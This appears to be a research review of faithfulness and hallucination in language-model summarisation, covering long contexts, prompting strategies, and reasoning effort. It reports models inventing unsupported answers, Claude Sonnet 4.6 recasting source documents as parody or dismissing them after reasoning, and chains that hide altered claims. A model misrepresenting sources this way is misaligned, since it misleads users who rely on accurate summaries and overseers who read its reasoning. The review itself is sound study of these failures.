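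"Perfect retrieval" is also only partly accurate. Du and colleagues tested retrieval in separate runs by asking the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. On the multiple-choice task, adding 30,000 tokens of essays left Llama's exact recitation rate at 97% but lowered its accuracy by 24 points. In other tests recitation also got worse, falling by 17 points for Llama on the variable task and by 29 for Mistral on the multiple-choice task. Even when a model has the evidence, it can fail to use it. In one answer, after 25,000 spaces, a model wrote that $x_2$ equals 100 and then left the sum unfinished on the grounds that it did not have the value of $x_2$.

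Adding blanks hurt larger models less. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and at most 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on the multiple-choice task, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it probably failed to give answers in the expected form. In that case, the drop would be weak evidence of worse reasoning. The researchers ran each experiment once, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

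Chroma's simplest task needed no search either. Models had to copy a list of one repeated word with a single different word in it, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". Every model got worse as the list grew, and at around 500 to 750 words most of the Gemini models began producing words that were not in the list. The output in this task grows with the input, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of input length from that of output length.

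### Training on mostly short texts

Masking hurt Llama more than blank spaces did on every task, even though masked tokens can't draw attention. This may be because training rarely includes the gaps that masking creates. Du and colleagues suspect that the uneven distribution of positions in training explains their results.

Long distances between tokens are rare in training because a text of $L$ tokens contains $L - 1$ pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is $L - 1$ tokens apart. Even if every training text filled the context window, pairs in the longest third of distances would make up only about a ninth of all pairs, and shorter texts reduce that share further.

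*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) tested whether training exposure matters by comparing models trained with different maximum lengths. Despite this difference, models reached similar effective context lengths if they had seen those distances between tokens about equally often. For example, two models each reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after seeing that distance about 100 billion times. This is the most direct evidence that training exposure matters, though 1,280 tokens is very short by current standards.

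Developers often extend a model's context window after most of its training is over. YaRN does this by rescaling the signals that represent position so that a longer text falls within the range the model was trained on. Chroma used it to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. An extended model can accept these longer inputs but may have had little training on them, so one might expect it to do well up to some length and then fail abruptly.

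Some models perform much worse once the input passes a certain length. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.56 until the input filled 40% of a 128,000-token window, then fell to 0.30 at 50%. They attribute the drop to several causes, including a position signal that repeats after about 63,000 tokens. But that calculation uses a single frequency, and the model combines many, so it could still tell distant positions apart after one signal repeats. They also used different texts at each length instead of lengthening the same ones, so the longer texts may have been harder to understand.

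*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that translation quality usually peaked with prompts of about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and then declined. The decline was gradual in some set-ups and abrupt in others, particularly for a Qwen model, whose outputs suddenly became longer near the limit of its context window. Gollapudi and colleagues' small model, trained on collections of 256 documents, stayed usable up to about ten times its training length and then collapsed. With 10,000 documents, it picked correctly 0.2% of the time, compared with 16% for a larger model trained for long contexts.

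Sudden collapses fit this explanation better than dilution, but they do not prove it. Dilution is gradual. With a lead of 10 points, the relevant token's weight falls smoothly from 26% at 64,000 tokens to 15% at 128,000. But even a gradual change inside the model can suddenly change its answers, because a slight shift in probabilities can put a wrong token ahead of the right one. GLM 4.6's jump in fabrication at 200,000 tokens is the kind of change one would expect from a training limit, though Roig's data cannot show whether that was the cause. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on texts of different lengths and checking whether the point of collapse moves.

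### From a missed fact to an invented one

None of these causes explains why a model that misses a fact goes on to invent one, since it could also say that it found no answer. When the source does contain the answer, the two steps multiply:

$$P(\text{invents}) = P(\text{misses the fact}) \times P(\text{gives an unsupported answer} \mid \text{misses the fact}).$$

Suppose a longer source raises the share of missed facts from 10% to 30%. If a model makes up an answer 90% of the time when it misses a fact, its share of invented answers would rise from 9% to 27%. If it does so 10% of the time, the share would rise from 1% to 3%, and most of its failures would be refusals.

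Real models differ in this way. When Chroma's distractors misled models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave confident wrong ones. Caution can also cause errors, as when Claude Sonnet 4 once claimed that the dates it needed were missing from the chat histories when they were there. GPT-5-mini's response to the instruction not to invent also shows that the second factor can change while the source stays the same.

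Wrong answers often come from nearby text. In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. For problems at the end, only 22% did, and the researchers attributed most of those matches to coincidence, since many answers are small whole numbers. A model that fails to find the right figure may therefore report a real figure that belongs to something else.

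The attention step may make this more likely. Because its weights sum to one, it returns a mixture of tokens even when none is relevant. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, the right document's share of the layer's output fell almost to zero, but the total output shrank by only about a third. Content from other documents had replaced it, so later layers received no obvious sign that anything was missing.

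The same researchers tried adding an empty option that can absorb attention when nothing matches well. With 10,000 documents, this raised the share of correct picks only from 0.2% to 2.5%. But the model always had to name a document, so the experiment could not show whether an empty option would help a model abstain.

Training also affects whether a model guesses or abstains. If a developer's reward scheme gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can only raise the model's score. Rewarding honest abstention would discourage guessing. The studies here compare finished models and did not vary these rewards, so they cannot show how much of the difference between Claude and GPT models is due to the rewards.

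The two-step account does not apply directly to Roig's fabrication probes, because the answer is missing from the documents at every length. The first probability is therefore always one, and any real rise in fabrication with length must come from a greater tendency to answer. Longer collections of leases and reports contain more near matches, which could make a wrong answer look supported. It may also be harder for a model to confirm that a fact is absent from 200,000 tokens than from 32,000.

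A model may also be more likely to acknowledge missing information when asked about it. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts into a short summary, then questioned it using only that summary. It answered 40% of the questions correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and invented nothing. In another test, they placed 20 unusual instructions in a long project conversation, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. After three rounds of compression, 46% of the instructions remained. Claude kept working with no sign of doubt and violated the instructions that had been lost.

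Summarising a document is more like the second test. The user does not ask about each fact, so nothing in particular prompts the model to check whether it still has the detail it needs for the next sentence.

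## Reasoning steps and thinking budgets in summarisation

Researchers have tried prompting models to summarise in stages and giving reasoning models different thinking budgets. The extra work can help a summary cover more of the source, but it has not reliably made summaries more faithful, and in some tests it made them less so.

Staged prompts for summaries date back to at least 2023. In a method called Chain of Density, Adams and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite a summary to mention more people, places and other entities without getting longer. Liu and colleagues report in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that annotators found the results comparable to human summaries.

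In *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation*, Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023) tried to improve faithfulness by having GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out the most important sentences and then write a summary guided by them. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the score from one automatic checker, FactCC, rose from 6 to 52 out of 100, but the score from another, QuestEval, rose only from 45 to 52. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the checker.

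### Eight prompting strategies

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared eight strategies using GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning. Their baseline prompt asked only for a concise, accurate summary with no outside information. The strategies differ in what the model can draw on besides the source when it writes the summary.

| Strategy | What the model has besides the source |
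|---|---|
| Chain of thought | A list of things to look for, such as people, dates, events and outcomes |
| Extract, then write | Important sentences copied from the source |
| Questions and answers | Model-written questions about the source, with answers |
| Cited summary | The source divided into sentences, which the summary must cite as evidence |
| Decomposition | A short summary of each chunk of the source |
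| Plan, then write | A plan that sets out the subject, goal, style and key information |
| Iterative refinement | Its own earlier draft and a critique of that draft |
| Self-consistency | Nothing extra: it writes several summaries and a judge model picks one |

Five of these strategies (extraction, questions and answers, decomposition, planning and refinement) pass text from an earlier step to the model, and faults in that text can carry over into the summary. Self-consistency avoids this, but its judge can only choose a summary, not repair one.

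The chain-of-thought prompt for news articles instructs GPT-4.1 to identify the people, dates and events "internally" and write only the final summary. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so it writes nothing before its answer, and the chain-of-thought condition tests a more detailed instruction rather than written reasoning.

Yuan and Zhang also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort. They used 100 documents from each of eight datasets, which included news, chats, how-to guides, scientific papers and extracts from novels, and ran each system once per document.

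### Quality against faithfulness

The study measures quality by how closely a summary resembles a human-written one, using ROUGE for wording and BERTScore for meaning. It measures faithfulness with the entailment-based checkers SummaC and AlignScore. The table gives averages over the eight datasets for prompts without example summaries. The last column gives the average AlignScore with the CNN and Daily Mail articles excluded.

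| System | BERTScore | SummaC | AlignScore | AlignScore without CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 34.5 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 85.2 | 34.1 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 32.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Decomposition | 85.1 | 30.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| o1 | 83.8 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Cited summary | 86.1 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 69.4 |
| Questions and answers | 85.2 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
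| Extract, then write | 86.1 | 33.8 | 61.7 | 64.5 |
| Chain of thought | 84.9 | 33.0 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then write | 84.9 | 29.5 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Iterative refinement | 85.7 | 31.7 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| Self-consistency | 86.2 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that quality trades off against faithfulness. Across the twelve systems, BERTScore and AlignScore had a correlation of −0.685 (p = 0.014). They say prompted strategies improve quality but reduce faithfulness, while built-in reasoning does the opposite.

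Much of this correlation comes from the three reasoning models, which have the lowest BERTScores. Among the nine GPT-4.1 systems, the correlation between the published averages is only about −0.31, and nine unrelated pairs would show a correlation at least that strong by chance about 40% of the time. GPT-5's low BERTScore may also reflect length more than quality. Its summaries of scientific papers were about 60% longer than those from the plain GPT-4.1 prompt, which makes them less similar to a short human abstract.

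GPT-5 had the highest average on both faithfulness metrics, but it beat GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt by less than one point on each. The other two reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored lower than plain-prompt GPT-4.1 on both. These results are evidence against reasoning having a general benefit for faithfulness.

Some of the published scores look wrong. Self-consistency chooses among several ordinary summaries, so it should score close to the plain prompt. But on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AlignScore was 6.4, compared with 83.5 for the plain prompt, while SummaC fell only from 45.5 to 40.4. Excluding those articles shrinks the gap in average AlignScore between the two systems from 12 points to 3.

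The chain-of-thought strategy also has identical faithfulness scores with and without examples in the prompt on all eight datasets, which suggests a copying error. On the extracts from novels, eight systems have AlignScores between 96 and 99, while the other four have scores between 67 and 73. When the prompt included two examples, all twelve scored between 65 and 79. The four low scores may therefore come from a different scoring run, and the ranking is weak evidence unless the summaries are rescored.

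Adding two examples also changed the ranking. The plain prompt's AlignScore fell to 57.6, below all eight strategies, while its SummaC score remained above all eight. So whether the strategies make GPT-4.1 less faithful depends on both the metric and the prompt.

### Human ratings and an automatic judge

Two PhD students rated summaries from five of the systems on scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to guides, using a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the average G-Eval faithfulness score over all eight datasets. G-Eval uses a GPT model as the judge.

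| System | Human: faithfulness | Human: completeness | Human: conciseness | G-Eval: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 | 4.96 |
| Self-consistency | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 | 4.97 |
| Decomposition | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Extract, then write | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 | 4.99 |

G-Eval gave every system a nearly perfect score. It ranked GPT-5 last and extract-then-write joint first, the reverse of the human ranking. A developer who relied on G-Eval would have concluded that faithfulness was no longer a problem and, if anything, chosen the system that people ranked last.

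The human ratings modestly support GPT-5's lead. It scored 0.2 points higher than the plain prompt on average, but lower on the how-to guides (4.45 against 4.60). Self-consistency did slightly better than the plain prompt, which is further reason to doubt its very low AlignScore. The poor result for extract-then-write contrasts with the large gains Zhang and colleagues measured with automatic metrics in 2023, although the model and documents were different.

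### How a conditional rule became a general one

One of the how-to guides covers julienning vegetables, or cutting them into thin sticks. In the guide, the sticks can be a little longer for eating raw, but for cooking "2–3 inches is best". The summaries from the plain prompt and GPT-5 kept this distinction, but the decomposition summary gave 2–3 inches as the length for all the sticks.

Decomposition splits the guide into chunks, summarises each one, and uses those summaries to guide the final version. The condition "if you're cooking with them" is only a few words long, so it is easy to lose when shortening a chunk. The final step would then start from a rule without its condition. Yuan and Zhang blame this loss of context, which is plausible. But the final step also receives the full guide, so the model could have restored the condition there, or dropped it only at that point.

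The decomposition summary also recommends a consistent size "to ensure even cooking and presentation", a reason that is not in the guide. The extract-then-write summary left out the final cutting step, which makes the instructions incomplete but adds nothing false.

The human-written reference contains the same error as the decomposition output. Its instruction is to chop the vegetable into chunks 2–3 inches long, with no mention of raw pieces. A metric based on similarity to the reference would not penalise this error and might reward it.

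The guides in this dataset average 608 tokens, short enough for GPT-4.1 to process without splitting them. Raters scored decomposition well below the plain prompt for faithfulness on these guides (4.15 against 4.60), but above it on the scientific tables (4.30 against 3.90). Splitting a text may do more harm when its statements depend on conditions given elsewhere, though one example is not enough to establish this.

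### Changing the thinking budget

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in training as well as in reasoning, so varying the reasoning within one model is a better test of its effect. Yuan and Zhang did this with GPT-5 on how-to guides, scientific papers and scientific tables. As they raised the reasoning setting from minimal to high, AlignScore fell steeply and SummaC less steeply, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same.

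They interpret this as "over-thinking", in which the model fills gaps in the source instead of compressing it. Another possibility is that more reasoning leads to more rewording, which can lower the scores even when the meaning is right. Systems in the study that reworded the source more tended to have lower SummaC scores. Human ratings at each reasoning setting would help separate the two explanations.

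The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 thinking tokens.

| Documents | Metric | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| News articles | SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Scientific tables | AlignScore | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
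| Scientific tables | SummaC | 30.7 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

AlignScore was highest at the middle budget for all three kinds of document, while SummaC scores followed no common pattern. On the scientific papers, the largest budget had the lowest AlignScore but the highest SummaC score. The ROUGE score of these summaries fell from 22.8 to 19.5 between the smallest and largest budgets, so the summaries did change, but it is unclear from these figures whether they became more or less faithful.

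Even the largest budget here is small next to the 32,768 tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro allows, so the test provides little evidence about long reasoning. Results on other tasks are also mixed. GPT-5.5's references were verifiable more often at high reasoning effort (84.8%) than at low effort (78.3%) in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). On factual questions, longer reasoning did not reduce hallucinations for most of the 14 models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025).

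### Models with and without reasoning

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations of up to 32,000 tokens. The models included five pairs, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. Completeness is the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary covers, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. The table lists the score without reasoning first.

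| Pair | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% → 56.8% | 92.9% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% → 60.0% | 94.2% → 93.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% → 61.7% | 95.5% → 95.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% → 68.9% | 95.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 60.1% → 71.7% | 96.2% → 95.7% |

Reasoning improved completeness in every pair but did not improve faithfulness in any. The losses in faithfulness were small. They were at most 0.4 points in the first three pairs, which probably use the same weights with reasoning switched on or off, and larger in the last two pairs, whose versions also differ in training.

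For Qwen3-235B, the share of unsupported facts rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. The automatic checker had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% against human labels, so its catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 74.2 points. If the checker was equally accurate on both versions, the true increase was about $1.4 / 0.742 \approx 1.9$ points.

Reasoning improved completeness most on long conversations. DeepSeek's reasoning model covered 58% of the key facts in screenplays, which averaged about 12,900 tokens, compared with 39% for the version without reasoning. In everyday chats of about 200 tokens, the figures were 86% and 82%. Qwen3-235B lost less faithfulness on long sources (0.2 points on screenplays and 0.4 on meetings) than on the four shorter types of conversation (1.5 to 2.4 points). Yuan and Zhang could not have seen much of this pattern because their longest dataset averaged only 6,514 tokens.

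DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning chains of nearly the same length for every type of conversation, while GLM-4.6 reasoned more about the simpler ones. GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens, yet only 93.1% of its facts had support. This does not show that its long chains caused the errors, because the models differ in other ways too.

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, compared o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with non-reasoning models and also found more factual inconsistencies in the reasoning models' summaries of dialogues. But it found these summaries less concise, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning generally improved conciseness. Part of the disagreement may come from how Zhou and colleagues define conciseness. They measure it by the share of sentences that contain a key fact, so a long summary can still score well.

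### Explicit checking on newer models

In their comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues also tried staged prompts on all five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the model had to list the three to five most important claims, find evidence for each and then write the summary. In another, it wrote a draft, checked it for errors and omissions, and revised it. Human raters compared the results with human-written summaries of 120 sources.

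With the default prompt, raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 68% of the time. This fell to 65% when the model listed claims first and to 64% when it revised a draft. Both methods seem to have helped a little, but with only 120 sources, chance could explain changes this small. Replacing the default prompt with a minimal instruction made a larger difference, raising the figure to 74%. For these models, clear instructions may matter at least as much as extra steps.

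The same study found that the human lead in faithfulness grew with source length. When language models judged summaries of scientific papers, the lead was 0.26 points out of 5 for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. The researchers did not test whether staged prompts narrow the gap on longer papers.

Instead of asking a model to check itself, one can use a separate checker. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries, then split these into sentences and selected a set that was relevant, well supported and not repetitive. With Llama 3 8B on groups of news articles, AlignScore rose from 59 to 73 and the MiniCheck score from 60 to 83. These scores may overstate the improvement, since the method itself selects sentences by an automatic support score, but human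 raters also found the selected summaries more consistent with the source, though slightly less coherent.

These summaries scored higher on faithfulness but resembled the human references less. Selection alone can therefore produce the trade-off that Yuan and Zhang attribute to reasoning.

### Sources that conflict with what the model has learned

Reasoning has done the most harm with sources that a model treats as false or offensive. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the central claim. In each pair, one claim agreed with what models generally hold to be true and the other contradicted it. The claims covered subjects including health, science, social bias and mathematics. The model had to report what the document said, whether or not it was true.

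On the contradicting documents, Llama 3.1 70B was faithful 69.6% of the time when it summarised directly and 54.3% when prompted to reason first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 66.7% to 10.3%. In its reasoning, it often assessed whether the source was credible, and its summaries then presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment. It also doubted documents with true claims, and its faithfulness on those dropped from 99% to 42%.

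These rates count hedged summaries, refusals and summaries that reverse the claim as unfaithful. A refusal adds no false statement, so the figures are not hallucination rates. They do show how reasoning can bring a model's beliefs into a task that should depend only on the source. Ordinary reports and meeting notes contain much less that conflicts with those beliefs, which may be why the losses in the conversation tests were so much smaller.

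When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning chain was most often about the structure or style of the summary and did not address whether the claim was true. In those cases, reading the chain would not have alerted someone checking the summary to the change.

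## Models trained to reason, and errors inside their chains

In early 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries of a set of articles, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, its predecessor without built-in reasoning, according to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Other checkers found a much smaller gap, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that training a model to reason makes it less faithful. In a sample that people checked, nearly all of R1's extra hallucinations were true or reasonable statements that the articles did not contain.

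### DeepSeek-R1 under different checkers

Vectara sells hallucination detection, and the 14.3% figure comes from its own product, HHEM. This classifier scores each summary from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (consistent). R1's median score of 0.91 was close to V3's 0.93, but its mean was 0.82, compared with 0.92 for V3. Most of R1's summaries therefore scored about as well as V3's, while a minority scored much worse.

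Vectara also scored the summaries with a method from Google's FACTS benchmark, which uses pairs of large language models as judges. It repeated the comparison with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and with GPT-4o. The table gives the hallucination rates.

| Checker | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
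| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

The judges flagged about one and a half times as many hallucinations in R1's summaries as in V3's, while HHEM flagged nearly four times as many. The judges also ranked o1 ahead of GPT-4o, the reverse of HHEM's order. Vectara's leaderboard had 1,000 articles at the time, so the gap between o1 and GPT-4o was only about five summaries by the judges' count and about nine by HHEM's. Gaps that small are weak evidence for either ranking, and Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more.

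For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people checked DeepSeek-R1's and DeepSeek-V3's summaries of 50 articles. For each article, the hallucination detector HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. The reviewers found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but judged 33 of R1's cases and 7 of V3's benign (true or reasonable). That leaves 13 for R1 and 12 for V3, so benign hallucinations account for 26 of R1's 27 extra cases.

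One article named the hosts of a programme called *Weekly Idol*, and R1 described it as a South Korean television show. Another reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", which R1's summary called a "cannabis grow house". These additions are still hallucinations, like the sentence about Oslo in the summary of the tram notice. In a summary of a police file, adding the word "cannabis" could matter a great deal if nobody had yet tested the plants.

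A simple language-model judge agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries in this sample, while HHEM agreed on 88%. The FACTS judges may therefore have given R1 low hallucination rates partly because they overlooked true additions. But the sample is not a fair comparison of the checkers, because it excludes every article on which HHEM passed both summaries, including any where HHEM missed a hallucination.

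Reasoning models have no general disadvantage on the leaderboard for FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues built at Vectara. The leaderboard covers summaries, question answering and writing text from data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 9.78% for a later version of R1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, had a rate of 6.65%, while o3-mini at high effort had 12.52%, close to GPT-4.1's 11.94%.

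The effect of reasoning training also differs between developers. Measured with HHEM, the hallucination rate rose from 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1.8% for its thinking version, and from 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 16.1% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer. Yu and colleagues report a similar spread on factual questions. Among 12 pairs of models, all four that learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning improved on both tests, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on one. The data and rewards also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

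### The harder leaderboard

In November 2025, Vectara launched a new leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. HHEM scores each model's summaries, and the hallucination rate is the share that score below 0.5. Refusals to summarise do not count as hallucinations, but Vectara reports how often each model answers.

Several reasoning models hallucinated in more than 10% of their summaries, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%). The lowest rate was 3.3%, for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Vectara split the articles into ten groups by length, rates were generally higher for longer articles. Rates were also higher for complex texts, such as an extract from a technical manual about how a chip starts up.

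Summary length may explain part of both findings. The prompt asks for a concise summary, but its only firm limit is 20% of the article's length, which allows 100 words for a 500-word article and 4,000 for a 20,000-word one. The leaderboard counts flawed summaries rather than flawed claims, so longer summaries are at a disadvantage because they contain more claims that could be flawed. Reasoning models would be at the same disadvantage if they wrote more, as GPT-5 did in Yuan and Zhang's tests. Vectara records each model's average summary length, so an easy first check would be to compare models with similar averages.

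The longer articles may also be more complex, and HHEM may be less accurate on them. Either problem could affect the length result. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it recommends its detector and correction tool to readers who want fewer hallucinations. This does not make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to want results from other checkers.

These leaderboards compare finished models that differ in much more than reasoning. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a case in which a single change, with everything else matched, improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable on facts. They found none, but they stress that the question remains open because most of the studies were not designed in a way that could answer it.

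### The same model with reasoning on and off

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested some models both with and without thinking. The models were given text descriptions of small simulated worlds and asked questions whose answers a program could check. In the first set of worlds, an agent moves through rooms on a grid, some with fires, floods or pressure plates. The second set uses chess positions, and the third uses records of commands typed into a computer terminal.

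The study counts any false answer as a hallucination, including a wrong prediction about what will happen next, which is a failure of inference but not necessarily an invented fact. The table gives error rates for two Claude models, first without thinking and then with it.

| Setting and type of question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: reading off observed facts | 3.7% → 1.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% |
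| Grid: remembering earlier observations | 3.8% → 3.8% | 5.0% → 6.2% |
| Grid: predicting consequences | 20.1% → 25.2% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Grid: all questions | 5.9% → 6.4% | 7.2% → 7.7% |
| Chess: reading the board | 28.0% → 22.7% | 33.3% → 10.7% |
| Chess: remembering a game without the board | 29.2% → 2.1% | 31.3% → 8.3% |
| Chess: predicting consequences | 50.0% → 48.0% | 49.0% → 44.0% |
| Chess: all questions | 33.3% → 24.7% | 39.7% → 19.8% |

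On the grids, thinking helped both models report what they had observed but made their predictions worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long chain gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. This harm does not seem to be general, because thinking improved predictions in chess, where the model has to imagine the board after one or two moves. It helped both Claude models slightly and cut GPT-5.5's errors on these questions from 43% to 1%.

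The cause may be specific to the grids. Some of the harder levels contain notice boards that contradict what the agent has seen, and models tended to trust the notices. Even an accurate notice could increase errors. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with the notice present and 28.4% without it. Thinking may make a model rely more on such notices, though the study did not test this.

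The terminal records, roughly 30,000 to 60,000 characters of real output, are more like ordinary source documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on questions about them rose steadily from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rose from 86.4% to 94.9% with some reasoning. But when the right answer was that the record did not settle the question, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning. It did better only at high effort, with 84.3% correct.

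By default, the researchers allowed 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer. A model with thinking switched off therefore had little room to reason, which probably exaggerates the benefits of thinking in chess and on the terminal records. The difference in limits cannot explain why thinking made the grid predictions worse.

### Questions asked without a source

Many claims about reasoning and hallucination come from tests in which the model answers from memory. In these tests, more thinking often changes how willing a model is to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 points between low and high effort. In 95.0% of the new errors, the model had abstained at low effort. Grok-3 mini's errors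 fell by 4.4 points, and in 93.1% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained instead of answering correctly.

The paper also describes chains that build a case for an early guess. Asked when a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", mentioned checking a CV and a website it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure". Wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain on average at low effort, and 17.2% at high effort. Because the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, the wrong answer came roughly three times as many tokens into the chain at high effort, although the paper describes it as appearing earlier.

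Thinking can also turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models general-knowledge questions with thinking on and off. For the 8B model, thinking turned wrong answers into right ones on 11.74% of all questions and right answers into wrong ones on 7.50%. With thinking on, the 8B model got wrong about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly with thinking off. The proportion was about one in five for the 1.7B model and one in ten for the 32B model. Thinking may not have caused all of these changes, since a model can give different answers to the same question in the same mode.

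More reasoning does not always make models more likely to answer. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about things that do not exist, such as the "Delta Air train crash". When asked what an invented term meant, gpt-oss-20b gave an answer 54.77% of the time at low reasoning effort and 41.01% at medium effort. However, its chains at medium effort often ran past the token limit, and the researchers counted only responses that reached a final answer. The medium-effort figure might have been higher or lower if every response had finished.

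These rates should not be applied to summaries or to questions about a document. The paper on test-time scaling argues that extra computation cannot give a fixed model new information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if that information is in neither the question nor the model's training data. When the prompt includes a source document, it supplies the information, and a longer chain can help the model find and combine it. Models also have fewer occasions to abstain when asked for a summary, so a change in their willingness to answer would affect the results differently.

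### From the chain to the answer

A mistake in a chain, such as the misread bus interval, reaches the summary only if the model copies it. The model may instead correct itself later in the chain or go back to the source when it writes the summary.

Models do sometimes copy their own errors into later steps. In a maths problem that Yu and colleagues analyse, a model needed the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. It wrote 29 instead of 1, made three similar mistakes, used the wrong values in later calculations and gave the wrong answer that followed from them. One example cannot show how often errors spread.

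For a more systematic test, Vectara put R1's chains into V3's prompt and told V3 to use them to write a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than its usual 3.9% and far below R1's 14.3%. This suggests that the chains were not the source of R1's additions, since V3 should otherwise have picked up many of them. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%.

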